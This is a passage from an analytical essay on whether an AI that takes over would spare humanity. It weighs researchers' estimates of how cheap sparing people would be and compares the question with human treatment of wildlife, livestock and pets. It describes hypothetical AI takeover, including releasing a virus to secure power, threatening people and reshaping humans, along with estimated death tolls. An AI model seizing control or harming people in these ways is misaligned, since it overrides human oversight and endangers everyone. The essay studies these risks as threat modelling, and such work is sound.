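Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between one billionth and one trillionth more resources by killing people. On Ord's figures, a billionth corresponds to a delay of about five years and a trillionth to a little under two days. Christiano expects the delay to be "more like a month than a year", though he says this is complicated to work out because it depends on how AI development unfolds. He thinks the delay would be hours or days on views like Soares's, which he finds implausible. Greenblatt guessed that the gain was well under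 one billionth, and thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

The resources needed to spare people also depend on how they live. Greenblatt expects preserving the Earth's environment to take more than keeping people in shelters, and shelters to take more than uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software. He thinks uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or less. He doesn't count uploading as death if the person consents to it, or would accept it on reflection. Soares is stricter, and thinks every plausible future for humanity includes something he would call death, such as a fire that consumes everyone's bodies, even if something of those people continues afterwards.

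None of these authors has modelled an AI's industrial growth, so the length of the delay is guesswork. The loss from a given delay is more certain. Ord finds that the proportion lost is about the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. He warns that his limits might not apply if the expansion of space were not accelerating. But an AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar proportion, about one part in 5 billion for each year of delay, because the Sun should shine for about another 5 billion years.

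Ord concluded that human civilisation had little reason to hurry. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, a month's delay would be worthwhile for an AI if studying living people improved its prospects by one part in 60 billion. A commenter under Soares's post complains that the argument for killing everyone leaves out such benefits from science and trade. But the AI might learn as much from records and a few captives, so its curiosity would not necessarily protect everyone.

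### Why a low price may not be enough

Some people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, known as effective accelerationists, argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky made his comparison with Bernard Arnault mainly to answer them. Arnault has $170 billion and could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but being that rich does not make him want to give you $77.

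Yudkowsky also imagines Arnault spending his money on random things. At $77 each, he could buy about 2.2 billion of them, but there are many more possible ways to spend $77, so any particular purchase would still be very unlikely. Yudkowsky argues only that a powerful mind will not give up even a small part of its wealth for something it has no interest in. He is not suggesting that Arnault has never done any good.

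The treatment of ants supports him. An engineer could probably dig up the nest in Hawking's example and carry it uphill in an afternoon, and the wages would be trivial next to the cost of a dam. Engineers don't do this because they don't care about the ants. So although sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, we can't count on the AI to do it if it is wholly indifferent to them.

The low cost of sparing people matters a great deal if the AI cares about them slightly. Scaled to Arnault's fortune, a month's delay would cost less than $3, and Christiano's range runs from 17 cents to $170. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most people and societies would spend much more than that on many goals, including protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't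 exist. This is good evidence that minds can have many minor concerns and still pursue larger goals, but all the minds in his examples are human.

Yudkowsky does not dispute that sparing people would take few resources. He says that if people could make an AI care about them, they would not need the solar system to be large in order to be spared. He and Christiano disagree about whether an AI would care, but both accept that it would not need to care very much to spare people.

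An AI might care about people a little and still refuse to give up even a billionth of its resources for them. If its resources were 20 billion galaxies, a billionth would be 20 galaxies. The AI could prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but still choose to keep the 20 galaxies if sparing people meant giving them up.

A commenter under Greenblatt's notes gives an example of how this could happen. Suppose the AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit of value and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Keeping eight billion people alive would then be worth eight million stars to it, so it would leave people the Sun. The commenter assumes that it would also slow down its industry for them. But Ord estimates that there are at least 10²¹ stars within reach, so the AI would lose more than 6,000 stars for each second of delay and would wait only about 21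 minutes. If its spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach a thousandth as many stars, and it would wait about two weeks.

The AI in this example puts a fixed value on human lives, so it will give up a smaller share of its resources for them as those resources grow. Other concerns grow with wealth. Someone who gives 1% of their income to charity gives more after a pay rise, while someone who would pay $20 to save a tree may still pay only $20 after winning the lottery. "Caring a little" can describe either kind of concern. The argument that slight caring would save people works best if the AI's concern is more like the charitable giving, because only a concern that grows with the AI's wealth would reliably make *w*, the share it was willing to give up, larger than *c*. Greenblatt acknowledges that the result depends on the AI's exact preferences.

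### Machines don't need a living planet

People protect air, water and the climate partly because they need them too, and many wild animals benefit even when nobody is thinking about them. After a smog killed thousands of people in London in 1952, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act of 1956 to protect people's health, and the birds in London's parks got cleaner air as well. Likewise, a law that keeps a river clean enough to drink from also helps the otters that live there.

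People would not get the same accidental benefit from an AI. It would need energy, metals and a way to get rid of heat, but it could do without soil, fresh water and oxygen. It might do better without oxygen, which corrodes metal. It could therefore ruin the conditions people need without harming itself, so to spare people it would have to preserve those conditions deliberately.

Andrew Critch describes how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story starts with software that helps managers run their companies. Companies that let it make more decisions work faster, and the others fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and electricity supply come to trade with one another and need nothing from companies outside their network. Their human workers leave with generous payments, and the public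 gets plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can easily sue them while consumers appear to be doing well.

People eventually realise that the companies are not working for their long-term survival, but by then the factories are everywhere and well defended, and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive. Nobody in the story decides to kill people. Critch blames the pressure to produce, which pushes each company in the same direction whatever its managers or machines intend. He doubts that making individual AIs or companies safe would be enough.

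The least believable part of the story is that people would let the companies become unstoppable. Governments can usually close a factory that poisons the water. In another version by Critch, some people ask their government to shut the companies down, but it can't do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for a living. That makes the failure easier to understand, though governments would still have to miss or waste many earlier chances. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) argues for keeping industries such as healthcare strong so that powerful businesses still have a commercial interest in human survival.

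Machines don't need living things, so an AI that didn't care about people would have no selfish reason to protect their air and water. That makes a good outcome less likely. But if the AI cared about people slightly, the same independence would make a good outcome more likely, because it could spare them while giving up almost nothing. This is partly because an AI could build most of what it wanted on the Moon or in the asteroid belt, whereas humans and wild animals compete for the same fertile ground.

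### When sparing people would cost much more

The estimates of a billionth or less assume an AI that is patient, secure and without rivals. Greenblatt lists several ways this could be wrong.

An impatient AI would value resources much less if it got them later. A human investor who wants a return of 5% a year treats a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4%, roughly 250 million times the loss from the galaxies that would move out of reach in that month. Even an AI that valued next year only a thousandth of a percent less than this one would lose close to one part in a million by waiting a month, and a very slight concern for people would no longer be enough to make it spare them. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also be less likely to take over. It would gain less from power that arrived later, and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

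Several AIs might also be racing one another. Suppose two equal rivals double their industry every ten days, and one waits a month to protect people. It would end the month with an eighth of its rival's industry. If they then divided everything in proportion to their industry, its share would fall from a half to a ninth. The delay would hardly reduce what the two AIs could get in total, but the one that waited would lose most of its share. They could avoid this by agreeing to both wait, which is why Greenblatt counts a race as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate.

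Killing people might also help an AI win power or keep it. If releasing a deadly virus raised its chance of a successful takeover from 99% to 99.1%, it would gain, on average, a thousandth of everything it hoped to win. That is about 60 million times what it would lose from a month's delay, so a slight concern for people would do little to prevent such deaths. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of the population, because they would find it harder to take over safely without doing so. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might do better by killing fewer people, for example if it still needed human allies for a while.

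Finally, an AI might care slightly about people but never get round to helping them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are almost always bad at small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, partly because any separate task takes time and attention. A person who likes hedgehogs may never put out a dish of water for them. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle such priorities better than people do, so he considers the problem plausible but unlikely.

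Christiano considers war between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Weak AIs trying to take over might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Or the AIs might want something besides resources that is bad for people. They might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or simply dislike humans. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them incidentally for their resources.

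In all of Christiano's more likely scenarios, the AI stands to gain something much more important than a billionth of its resources, so a low *c* offers little protection. But a low *c* is a strong reply to the claim that an AI would kill everyone just to collect a bit more energy.

### Aliens and simulations

An AI might also spare people because it hoped someone else would reward it for doing so. It might expect to meet aliens who cared about humans and would pay for them, and Soares accepts that it could plausibly save people's brain states to sell. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation. Christiano suggests that people who survived elsewhere in the universe, or in another branch of history, could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. If an AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of this, and the reward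 was worth a thousandth of what it hoped to gain, being kind would be worth a billionth of its resources, or about 60 times what it would lose from a month's delay. Greenblatt takes these possibilities seriously, but he notes that the other parties might have better uses for their resources, and that the AI would have to care about such offers. A commenter on his notes doubts that aliens would make such an offer, because they would have to miss humans so much that a trillion happy beings somewhere else would not make up for the loss. Neither possibility affects how people treat ants, since builders don't spare anthills in case a distant buyer wants them or the building site is a test.

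### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt estimates a roughly 70% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive and that this motive would be enough. He puts the chance of such a motive at 85%, counting both the AI's own concern and offers from others. If the motive is small, he thinks there is about a 20% chance that it would not be enough, because of problems such as impatience and races.

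He then allows for about a 30% chance that the AI would be willing to give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people, a willingness that would probably outweigh most of those problems. That reduces the 20% to about 15%. He also makes a small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. These adjustments give the table's figures for industrial expansion, to which he adds two other causes of death.

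| Cause of death | Effect on people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to do something as bad | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. Greenblatt adds the three chances of extinction and rounds the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25% of the population to the expected deaths. Overall, he therefore estimates that about half of the people alive at the time would die.

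He defines extinction as every human dying because of the takeover and within 300 years of it. He also counts people as dead if the AI changes them into very different people without their consent, for example by rewiring them to approve of it. His figures don't account for the possibility that we already live in a simulation, which he calls a huge complication.

Christiano also gives a figure of about 50%, but his is the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, while Greenblatt's is the average share of people who would die. The two figures are compatible but not independent, because both men rely on similar guesses about the cost of sparing people and how likely an AI is to care. Neither thinks the exact number should change much about what people do. Christiano says the chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptably high at 10%, 50% or 90%.

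Greenblatt's result depends heavily on the 85% he starts with. The commenter who doubts the aliens puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, and most of that comes from possible trade with aliens. If we replace the 85% with that range and keep Greenblatt's 15% chance that a small motive would fail, the chance that an AI would have a sufficient motive to protect people from its industrial expansion falls to between 9% and 13%. The commenter and Greenblatt can agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing people and still reach almost opposite conclusions about whether people would survive.

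## What does human treatment of wild animals and livestock predict?

How people treat other animals is one of the few pieces of evidence about whether an AI would care about people. People are far more powerful than any other species and gain little by being nice to most of them, but they are sometimes nice anyway.

### Christiano's argument from human kindness

Christiano made the hopeful argument in an exchange with Soares. He used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and wanting them to get what they want. An agent here is anything with preferences, so a cow counts. He measured a mind's kindness by the share of its resources it would devote to this. Kindness is therefore one possible source of *w*.

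The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weak agents.
2. An AI could spare people with far less than a millionth of its own.
3. People are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed.
4. So it would be strange to feel sure that an AI will be a million times less kind than people are.

Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. For humanity, a trillionth is the $100 a year mentioned earlier. Christiano thinks a billionth would be enough to keep people physically alive. An AI that devoted only a trillionth might store people's brain states instead, and he grants that the difference is important.

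He says people kill cows when it meaningfully helps them achieve something else, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He doesn't claim that people are very kind.

### What people spend on nature

Nobody tracks spending on the preferences of weak agents, but there are estimates of spending on nature as a whole. The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) estimates that $220 billion was spent in 2023 on "nature-based solutions", which include protecting, restoring and managing ecosystems. Private sources provided $23 billion of this, and governments paid the rest.

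According to UNEP's *For every dollar we spend protecting nature, we spend $30 destroying it* (2026), raising spending on nature to $571 billion a year would take 0.5% of global output. That implies world output of around $110 trillion, of which people spend about 0.2% on nature.

| | Dollars a year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Activities that harm nature | 7.3 trillion | 66,000 |
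| Nature-based solutions | 220 billion | 2,000 |
| Private money for nature-based solutions | 23 billion | 200 |
| One millionth of world output | 110 million | 1 |
| One trillionth of world output | 110 | 0.000001 |

Not all of the $220 billion reflects kindness to animals. Someone may plant mangroves to protect a town from floods without caring about the crabs that live in them. But Christiano's claim would hold even if people spent only one dollar in a thousand for the animals' own sake, because that would still be $220 million, or two millionths of world output.

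Conservation also differs from kindness in that it can involve killing some animals to protect others. This difference matters more for the comparison with AI because the animals killed are weak agents too. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, is one of the successes of 2026. Artensterben's *2026* (2026), a summary of that July's update to the international Red List of species at risk, reports that its numbers have risen from about 300 in the late 1970s to between 2,000 and 3,000. It still occupies only about 0.04% of its original range. Much of the work to save it was controlling foxes and feral cats, which in practice usually means killing them.

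An AI that treated people as Australia treats numbats might keep a few thousand of them in a reserve and consider humanity saved. Christiano's argument is about individuals who already exist, so spending on animal rescue and enforcing cruelty laws is better evidence for it than spending on saving species. Rescue and enforcement spending very probably also passes his test, because a millionth of world output is $110 million a year and the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, alone spends more than that.

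The animals' situation looks much worse than the budget. Governments have formally protected about 17% of the world's land, though much of it is high, cold or dry ground that few people wanted to farm. Farm mammals weigh about 30 times as much as all wild land mammals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten per person, and most of them are chickens.

The latest Red List classifies 50,633 of the 180,090 species assessed, or 28%, as threatened, according to *Is Planet Earth Facing a New Mass Extinction?* from the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria. The July edition listed 951 as extinct, according to El Comercio's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500*. The true number is higher, since some species disappear before anyone has described them. Scientists first described the little bettong, a rabbit-sized marsupial, in 2025, and it entered the list as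 extinct a year later.

### Why a generous share doesn't save them

People can spend 2,000 times Christiano's millionth on nature and still do enormous damage, because many animals are expensive to spare. UNEP puts spending on activities that harm nature at $7.3 trillion, about 33 times what people spend on nature. Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1* reports that private investors supplied $4.9 trillion of this, mainly for utilities, industry, energy and basic materials. Governments supplied the other $2.4 trillion in subsidies for things like fossil fuels, farming and transport.

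The people who spend this money want electricity, food and roads, and the damage to nature is a side effect. A tenth of the total is $730 billion a year, more than three times what people now spend on nature. Redirecting some of that would be painless, because a government can save money by ending a subsidy, but much of it would mean giving up things people value.

A few species seem to have met almost the same fate as Hawking's ants. *Travunijana tribunicae*, an underground snail from Bosnia and Herzegovina, lived in springs that are now under a reservoir. Nobody has recorded it since the reservoir filled in 1967. Another snail was found regularly near Graz in Austria until engineers built a road tunnel through its habitat in the 1980s. The Red List now classifies both as possibly extinct.

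Keeping some of these snails in a tank would probably not have cost much, so expense doesn't explain every loss. Saving a species also requires people to notice it in time and know how to look after it. When Lake Pețea in Romania almost dried up in 2014 because people had pumped out too much groundwater, its thermal snail was already being kept in captivity. Attempts to breed it failed, and the last snail died in 2016.

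*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about life under superintelligent AI, says that preserving a species is difficult partly because it can be hard to notice the harm human activity is doing, get everyone to stop, and live with the damage the animal itself does. An AI with secure control of the world would have much less trouble with any of this. It would certainly know that people existed, and it would not have to persuade separate authorities to stop harming them.

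The comparison with wildlife therefore looks more encouraging for people than the Red List suggests. People give up a fairly large share of their resources for wild animals, but the animals still do badly because sparing them all would take a much larger share. An AI that gave 0.2% of its resources to people would be giving two million times the one-billionth share that Christiano thinks is enough to keep them alive.

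One commenter under the post is not reassured. He says that people have a bad record of deliberately making even modest sacrifices to avoid harming others, and that they can want something without wanting it enough to make it happen. The snail example partly supports this, since most people would say they'd rather the snail near Graz had survived, but nobody moved it. Another commenter replies that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough for humans. The first commenter accepts this but adds that people wouldn't get to choose what their continued existence meant.

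### Livestock

Wild animals mostly suffer because they are in the way of human projects. A reservoir, for example, can wipe out a snail that nobody was thinking about. Livestock suffer because they are useful to people, as when an owner deliberately cages a hen to make eggs cheaper.

Eggs give some idea of how much people will pay to treat a useful animal better. Farmers produce roughly 1.6 trillion of them a year. If keeping every hen out of a cage added three cents to the cost of each egg, the total would be about $48 billion a year, or a little over 0.04% of world output. People have paid part of this through European bans on the barest cages and by buying free-range eggs. They have not paid the rest, even though hens are easy to find and farmers know how to keep them without cages.

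This doesn't refute Christiano, since he claimed only that people would give more than a millionth of their resources, and better housing for hens would take hundreds of times that. But it does show that giving a few millionths would do very little for an animal that people profit from treating badly.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people would escape this problem. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract value from them, and the post holds that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no practical use for humanity. If so, it would have no reason to keep people in bad conditions, just as people have no reason to keep sparrows in battery cages. The argument is good, but it applies only once AIs have stopped needing people. While AIs still relied on human workers, they could have reasons to work them hard, and they might need living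 subjects for some experiments.

What happens to animals that people no longer use depends on how the animals got their food. Sei whales numbered about 15,000 in the mid-1970s, after decades of whaling. Alsumaria reports that there are now about 45,000, thanks to international protection from hunting. The whales could recover because they fed themselves, in an ocean that people didn't want for much else. Draft horses relied on their owners for food, so their numbers fell when tractors replaced them. If an AI took over, people would at first be able to feed themselves, like the whales, but they could go on doing so only if the AI left them the land.

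An AI might also want something from people other than work. Because people like a particular kind of chicken meat, breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking. In the exchange between Christiano and Soares, one commenter suggests, in what he calls a very speculative comment, that if an AI trained on text did value something human-like, its ideal might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text. An AI with that preference could reshape people to fit it, much as breeders reshaped chickens.

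### What the cow wants

Soares doubts that people are kind in the sense Christiano's argument requires. He calls this sense "pseudokindness" because he thinks the word "kindness" has too many other connotations. A pseudokind mind spends some share of its resources on satisfying the preferences of weak agents that already exist. Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on this in precisely the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doesn't think people themselves spend even a millionth of their resources on it.

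He says he might pay $5 to have the preferences of all the world's fish satisfied, but not if he could spend the same $5 on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to rise above their present state and learn "the meaning of friendship". He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would also teach it about friendship before simply fulfilling its desires. On this account, people want to help weaker beings, but they also want to improve them by human standards.

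If Soares is right, it matters less that sparing people would take few resources. He points out that a mind can easily decline to devote even a trillionth of its resources to something if it prefers a slightly different alternative. The AI would then use those resources for a version of humanity that it preferred to the existing one.

Soares also thinks there are many ways to satisfy someone's preferences, and that most would go badly for people. An AI that granted everybody's wishes might leave only the most careful wishers alive and well. It would have to choose between what people said they wanted, what their behaviour suggested they wanted, and what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares asks whether such an AI would let a baby grow up. He compares the problem to giving great power to teenagers, who may hold foolish philosophies and commit to them permanently.

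Christiano answers that people do care a little about the actual cow getting what it wants. If they only liked the look of cows, some highly optimised cow-shaped object would satisfy them better. He thinks most people who tried to help some creatures, and found that the creatures hated the help, would try something else. He allows that some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, might continue anyway, but he considers this unusual.

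Christiano imagines a weaker species that can talk and whose wishes are about as consistent as ours, waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will let the species get on with its life using a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure the humans will have strong opinions about how the species' society should look, and will transform it into something as bad as being murdered. Christiano finds the first outcome much more believable, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually have some idea of autonomy and leave them to run their own affairs. He thinks an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of what people would want on reflection to avoid killing them.

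Soares worries mainly that creatures could agree to each change as it comes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, and less about help they would hate immediately. This could happen to people, and arguably already does with some of their gadgets. But it is an argument that AI would change people, and only a weak argument that it would kill them. Another commenter observes that people's wish not to die is so simple and deep that almost any attempt to work out their preferences should find it. Soares partly conceded this, saying the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with unintended goals would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred.

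The way people treat animals gives each of them some support. Most wildlife protection consists of leaving animals alone in a place where they can live. Artensterben reports that more than 30 deep-sea mollusc species are not threatened because they live in protected areas where mining is banned. No one is trying to improve these molluscs, which fits Christiano's picture. But nobody knows how to improve a deep-sea limpet, so this restraint is weak evidence of what people would do if they could. Where people have been able to change animals, through thousands of years of breeding, they have changed them a great deal, usually for human benefit.

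Affection doesn't guarantee that people will respect an animal's wishes either. The desert rain frog, a small round frog from the coast of Namibia and South Africa, became famous online for its squeaky call. El Comercio reports that its popularity has increased demand for it as a pet. This demand adds to the main threats to the frog, which are diamond mining and energy projects.

### Pandas, earwigs and botflies

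On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI with a humanlike wish to protect nature would not treat people well, because human conservation is selective. People work to save the panda, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog get little attention and die out. People might prefer to eliminate some species, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

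Yudkowsky and Soares think the wish to preserve nature is mixed up with everything else people value, including beauty and the avoidance of pain. Their hardest case is parasites like the botfly and the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh. They ask whether most people, given the technology, would keep these insects exactly as they are. People could instead alter the larvae to anaesthetize their hosts, or the flies to lay their eggs in plants.

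People have gone further than this with the screwworm. In the twentieth century, governments drove it out of the United States and Mexico by releasing huge numbers of sterile flies, mainly to protect cattle. Soares thinks people might also change whole ecosystems. He says in *But why would the AI kill us* that people who decided to preserve the environment might well make deep changes to it, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way would leave something that only resembled humanity.

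Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might find some human states of mind as abhorrent as people find the screwworm's habits. It might then breed new humans with music or loneliness edited out, or make changes nobody could predict. Music is a slightly odd example, since people object to the screwworm because of what it does to its victims. An AI that reasoned the same way about people would more likely start with war, or with how they treat pigs. Many people would welcome some of those changes, though they might not want an AI to impose them.

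The analogy also leaves out people's ability to tell an AI what they want. An AI could ask them whether they would accept a change, and they could say no and explain why, whereas humans cannot ask a botfly whether it would mind laying its eggs in a plant. Their answer would protect them only if the AI cared about it, but the AI could not use ignorance of their wishes as an excuse.

An AI could be selective among people as well as species. If it kept only the people it found interesting, most people would die even though humanity survived.

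### One example of an intelligent mind

Christiano's argument treats humans as a sample of intelligent species, but the sample contains only one species. Yudkowsky, as Christiano summarises him, thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, were often allied with their neighbours, understood one another partly through empathy, and in some cases adopted religions that taught them to be good. Another species would probably not have had the same history, so Yudkowsky, as Christiano understands him, gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs a chance close to zero.

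Christiano thinks a long list of causes supports the opposite conclusion. If each cause independently adds a bit of kindness, the variation in total kindness between kinds of mind, relative to the average, falls with the square root of the number of causes. With ten similar causes, it is about a third of what it would be with one. Other minds would have different accidents, but some of those would probably make them kinder too.

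This works only if each cause can produce some kindness without the others. If a mind needed all ten to be kind, and had an independent, even chance of getting each one, fewer than one mind in a thousand would be kind. Christiano says that each cause on Yudkowsky's list seems to contribute separately, and that together they don't look like a special combination that kindness depends on. That is plausible for a tiny amount of kindness, which surely doesn't require religion, empathy and trade all at once. But nobody has tested it, and an AI might lack most of the causes together because it never had ancestors who lived in small groups.

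Another objection is that Christiano chose to ask about kindness because humans happen to be kind. Any species might notice its own quirks and assume that they were common among intelligent minds. People like ice cream, but they would be foolish to expect aliens to like it. Christiano replies that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so humans would have had reason to ask about kindness even if they weren't kind themselves. He is right that this removes one source of bias, but the evidence still comes from only one species.

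Soares paraphrases the resulting view as starting from about a 50% chance that a new kind of mind would care a little about weaker creatures. Arguments about the peculiar history of humans might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%. He suspects that much of the disagreement is about what counts as caring. He could accept the reasoning for an AI that granted wishes within a budget, but is much more sceptical that an AI would do right by people in a way they would recognise.

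Another critic says that Christiano overestimates how common and how strong human kindness is. Saint Francis preached to animals, while other people have denied that animals can suffer. This variation matters because the 0.2% that people spend on nature is an average, and a single AI might resemble one of the many people who give nothing. But the amount in dispute, a trillionth, is so small that almost everybody gives that much. A trillionth of an eighty-year life is about 2.5 milliseconds, and braking once for a squirrel takes longer.

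Human behavior is also evidence that AIs might have motives other than kindness. One commenter asks why an AI with a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power, or of watching enemies suffer. He would rather an AI killed everyone than find out what one with a mixture of such desires would do with people. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, but thinks training gives AIs much less reason to be spiteful than evolution gave humans. The human example can't help much with the separate question of whether training would make AIs kind, since nobody trained humans.

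Human treatment of animals also comes from minds with limited power and little time to think. A commenter who expects kindness to change under long reflection compares it to earlier people's efforts to please sky gods. Their descendants stopped because they no longer believed the gods existed, not because they had decided to be harsh to them. He thinks an AI, or a much wiser human, might come to see "the preferences of existing weak agents" as an equally confused idea. Christiano doubts that people would drop 99% of their kindness if they had long enough to reflect, and thinks most people would be sceptical of anyone who claimed to know that they would. Neither can cite a case, because no human society has yet had the power to remake cows completely, or centuries to decide whether to do so.

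## Could people end up like pets or zoo animals?

Pets get more from people than almost any wild or farmed animal. Owners feed them, take them to the vet and sometimes let them sleep on the bed, although most pets do no useful work. If an AI felt about people the way people feel about their dogs, it would devote far more than a billionth of its resources to people.

### Minsky, Wozniak, Musk and Tegmark

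The best-known version of the comparison comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Darrach (1970) interviewed him for Life magazine about computers that might one day run the economy or the nuclear defences. Minsky said that switching off such a system would be like cutting off a country's food supply. Once computers had control, people might never get it back, and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." He later said that Darrach had misquoted him elsewhere in the article, on a forecast of human-level AI within three to eight years, so the wording here may not be exact either. But he clearly meant that people could end up worse off than pets.

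Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, used to be scared of machines taking charge, but he came to think that in hundreds of years they would probably treat people much as people treat dogs, and that this would turn out well (Snyder, 2015, *Apple’s co-founder*). He thought the machines would be clever enough to know that they had to keep nature, including people, and would help people because they were the "gods originally". ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reports that he had started feeding his own dog filet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others". He sounded less sure in an interview described in Trusted Reviews' *Apple’s Steve Wozniak*, where he asked whether people would be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on, and said he didn't know.

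Elon Musk meant the comparison with pets as a warning. In StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that people would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky. Tyson added that the machines might breed docile humans and get rid of the violent ones, according to *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’* (Siegel, 2015). Musk also worried about what an AI would try to maximise. If that was human happiness, the AI might kill the unhappy people, capture the rest and inject dopamine and serotonin into their brains.

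*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In another, the AI makes people as happy as it can while hiding so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that he had misgivings about all twelve, however positive he tried to make them sound.

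Of these four men, only Wozniak gave reasons why machines would want to keep people at all, and his reasons are weak. People who want to preserve nature have still let many species die out, and nobody knows whether an AI would feel grateful to its makers.

### Why people keep pets

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that certain features of babies, such as a large head, round cheeks and big eyes, make adults want to look after them. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this in 2009 by editing photographs of babies. They gave some faces rounder outlines, higher foreheads and bigger eyes, and made others narrower, with lower foreheads and smaller eyes. The 122 students who rated the photographs found the babies with exaggerated infant features cuter and were keener to take care of them.

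Marta Borgi and colleagues ran a similar study in 2014 using pictures of dogs and cats as well as people. They showed children aged three to six images that differed only in how babyish the face was, asked which were cuter, and tracked the children's eyes. The children preferred the more babyish faces and looked at them more, and the effect was not limited to human faces.

These experiments can't explain pet keeping on their own, because rating a picture takes a few seconds and keeping a dog can mean ten years of care. But they fit a simple account of how pet keeping began. Human babies are helpless for years, so ancestors who found them irresistible left more descendants, and puppies happen to set off the same response.

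People also keep pets for other reasons. Dogs provide company for people who live alone, herd sheep and guard houses. Cats catch mice, and a rare breed can bring its owner status.

Together these motives can make people very generous. Americans spend roughly $150 billion a year on their pets, which is more than a thousandth of the world's economic output and over a million times the share that Christiano thinks would keep humanity alive. But they spend it on the animals they have chosen, and American shelters still kill several hundred thousand dogs and cats a year, mostly because nobody has adopted them.

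### Would an AI have any of these motives?

An AI has no helpless young and faced no evolutionary pressure to care for them. It could still have picked up something like the human response to babyish features from text written by people who feel it, or from training that rewarded it for being warm towards users. Even then, adult humans might not trigger the response, since people who feel it strongly feel it more towards kittens than towards middle-aged men.

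Companionship looks like an even weaker motive. An AI would keep people for company only if it were capable of something like loneliness and people were the best cure for it. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, a three-second wait for a reply would be like fifty minutes. It could get quicker and better-informed company by running another copy of itself.

Work is no more promising in the long run as a reason to keep people, because an AI might replace them with better workers, just as it might replace them with better trading partners. One suggestion is that an AI would keep a small group of people as a backup, in case a disaster disabled its machines and someone had to restart them. Spare machines in sealed bunkers would probably be more reliable. The AI would also want these people to be obedient enough to be safe, but obedient people might lack the independence of mind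 that made them useful.

If there were several AIs, one might keep a collection of the original humans for status, much as people pay a great deal for original paintings even when copies look identical. But this would require AIs that cared about impressing one another, and the collection would probably include only a small fraction of the world's eight billion people.

Most of the motives behind pet keeping depend on facts about people that an AI need not share. An AI would most likely get those motives through its training. This reverses the comparison with dogs, because people are currently shaping AI much as breeders shape dogs.

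### What happened to the wolves

Dogs descend from wolves that began living alongside people at least 15,000 years ago. Measured by population, they have done far better than wolves, with several hundred million dogs in the world and only a few hundred thousand wolves.

But the animals that flourished were no longer wolves. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev showed how quickly such a change can happen. From 1959, he bred silver foxes from fur farms and let only the tamest in each generation have pups. By the sixth generation, some whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, much as dogs do.

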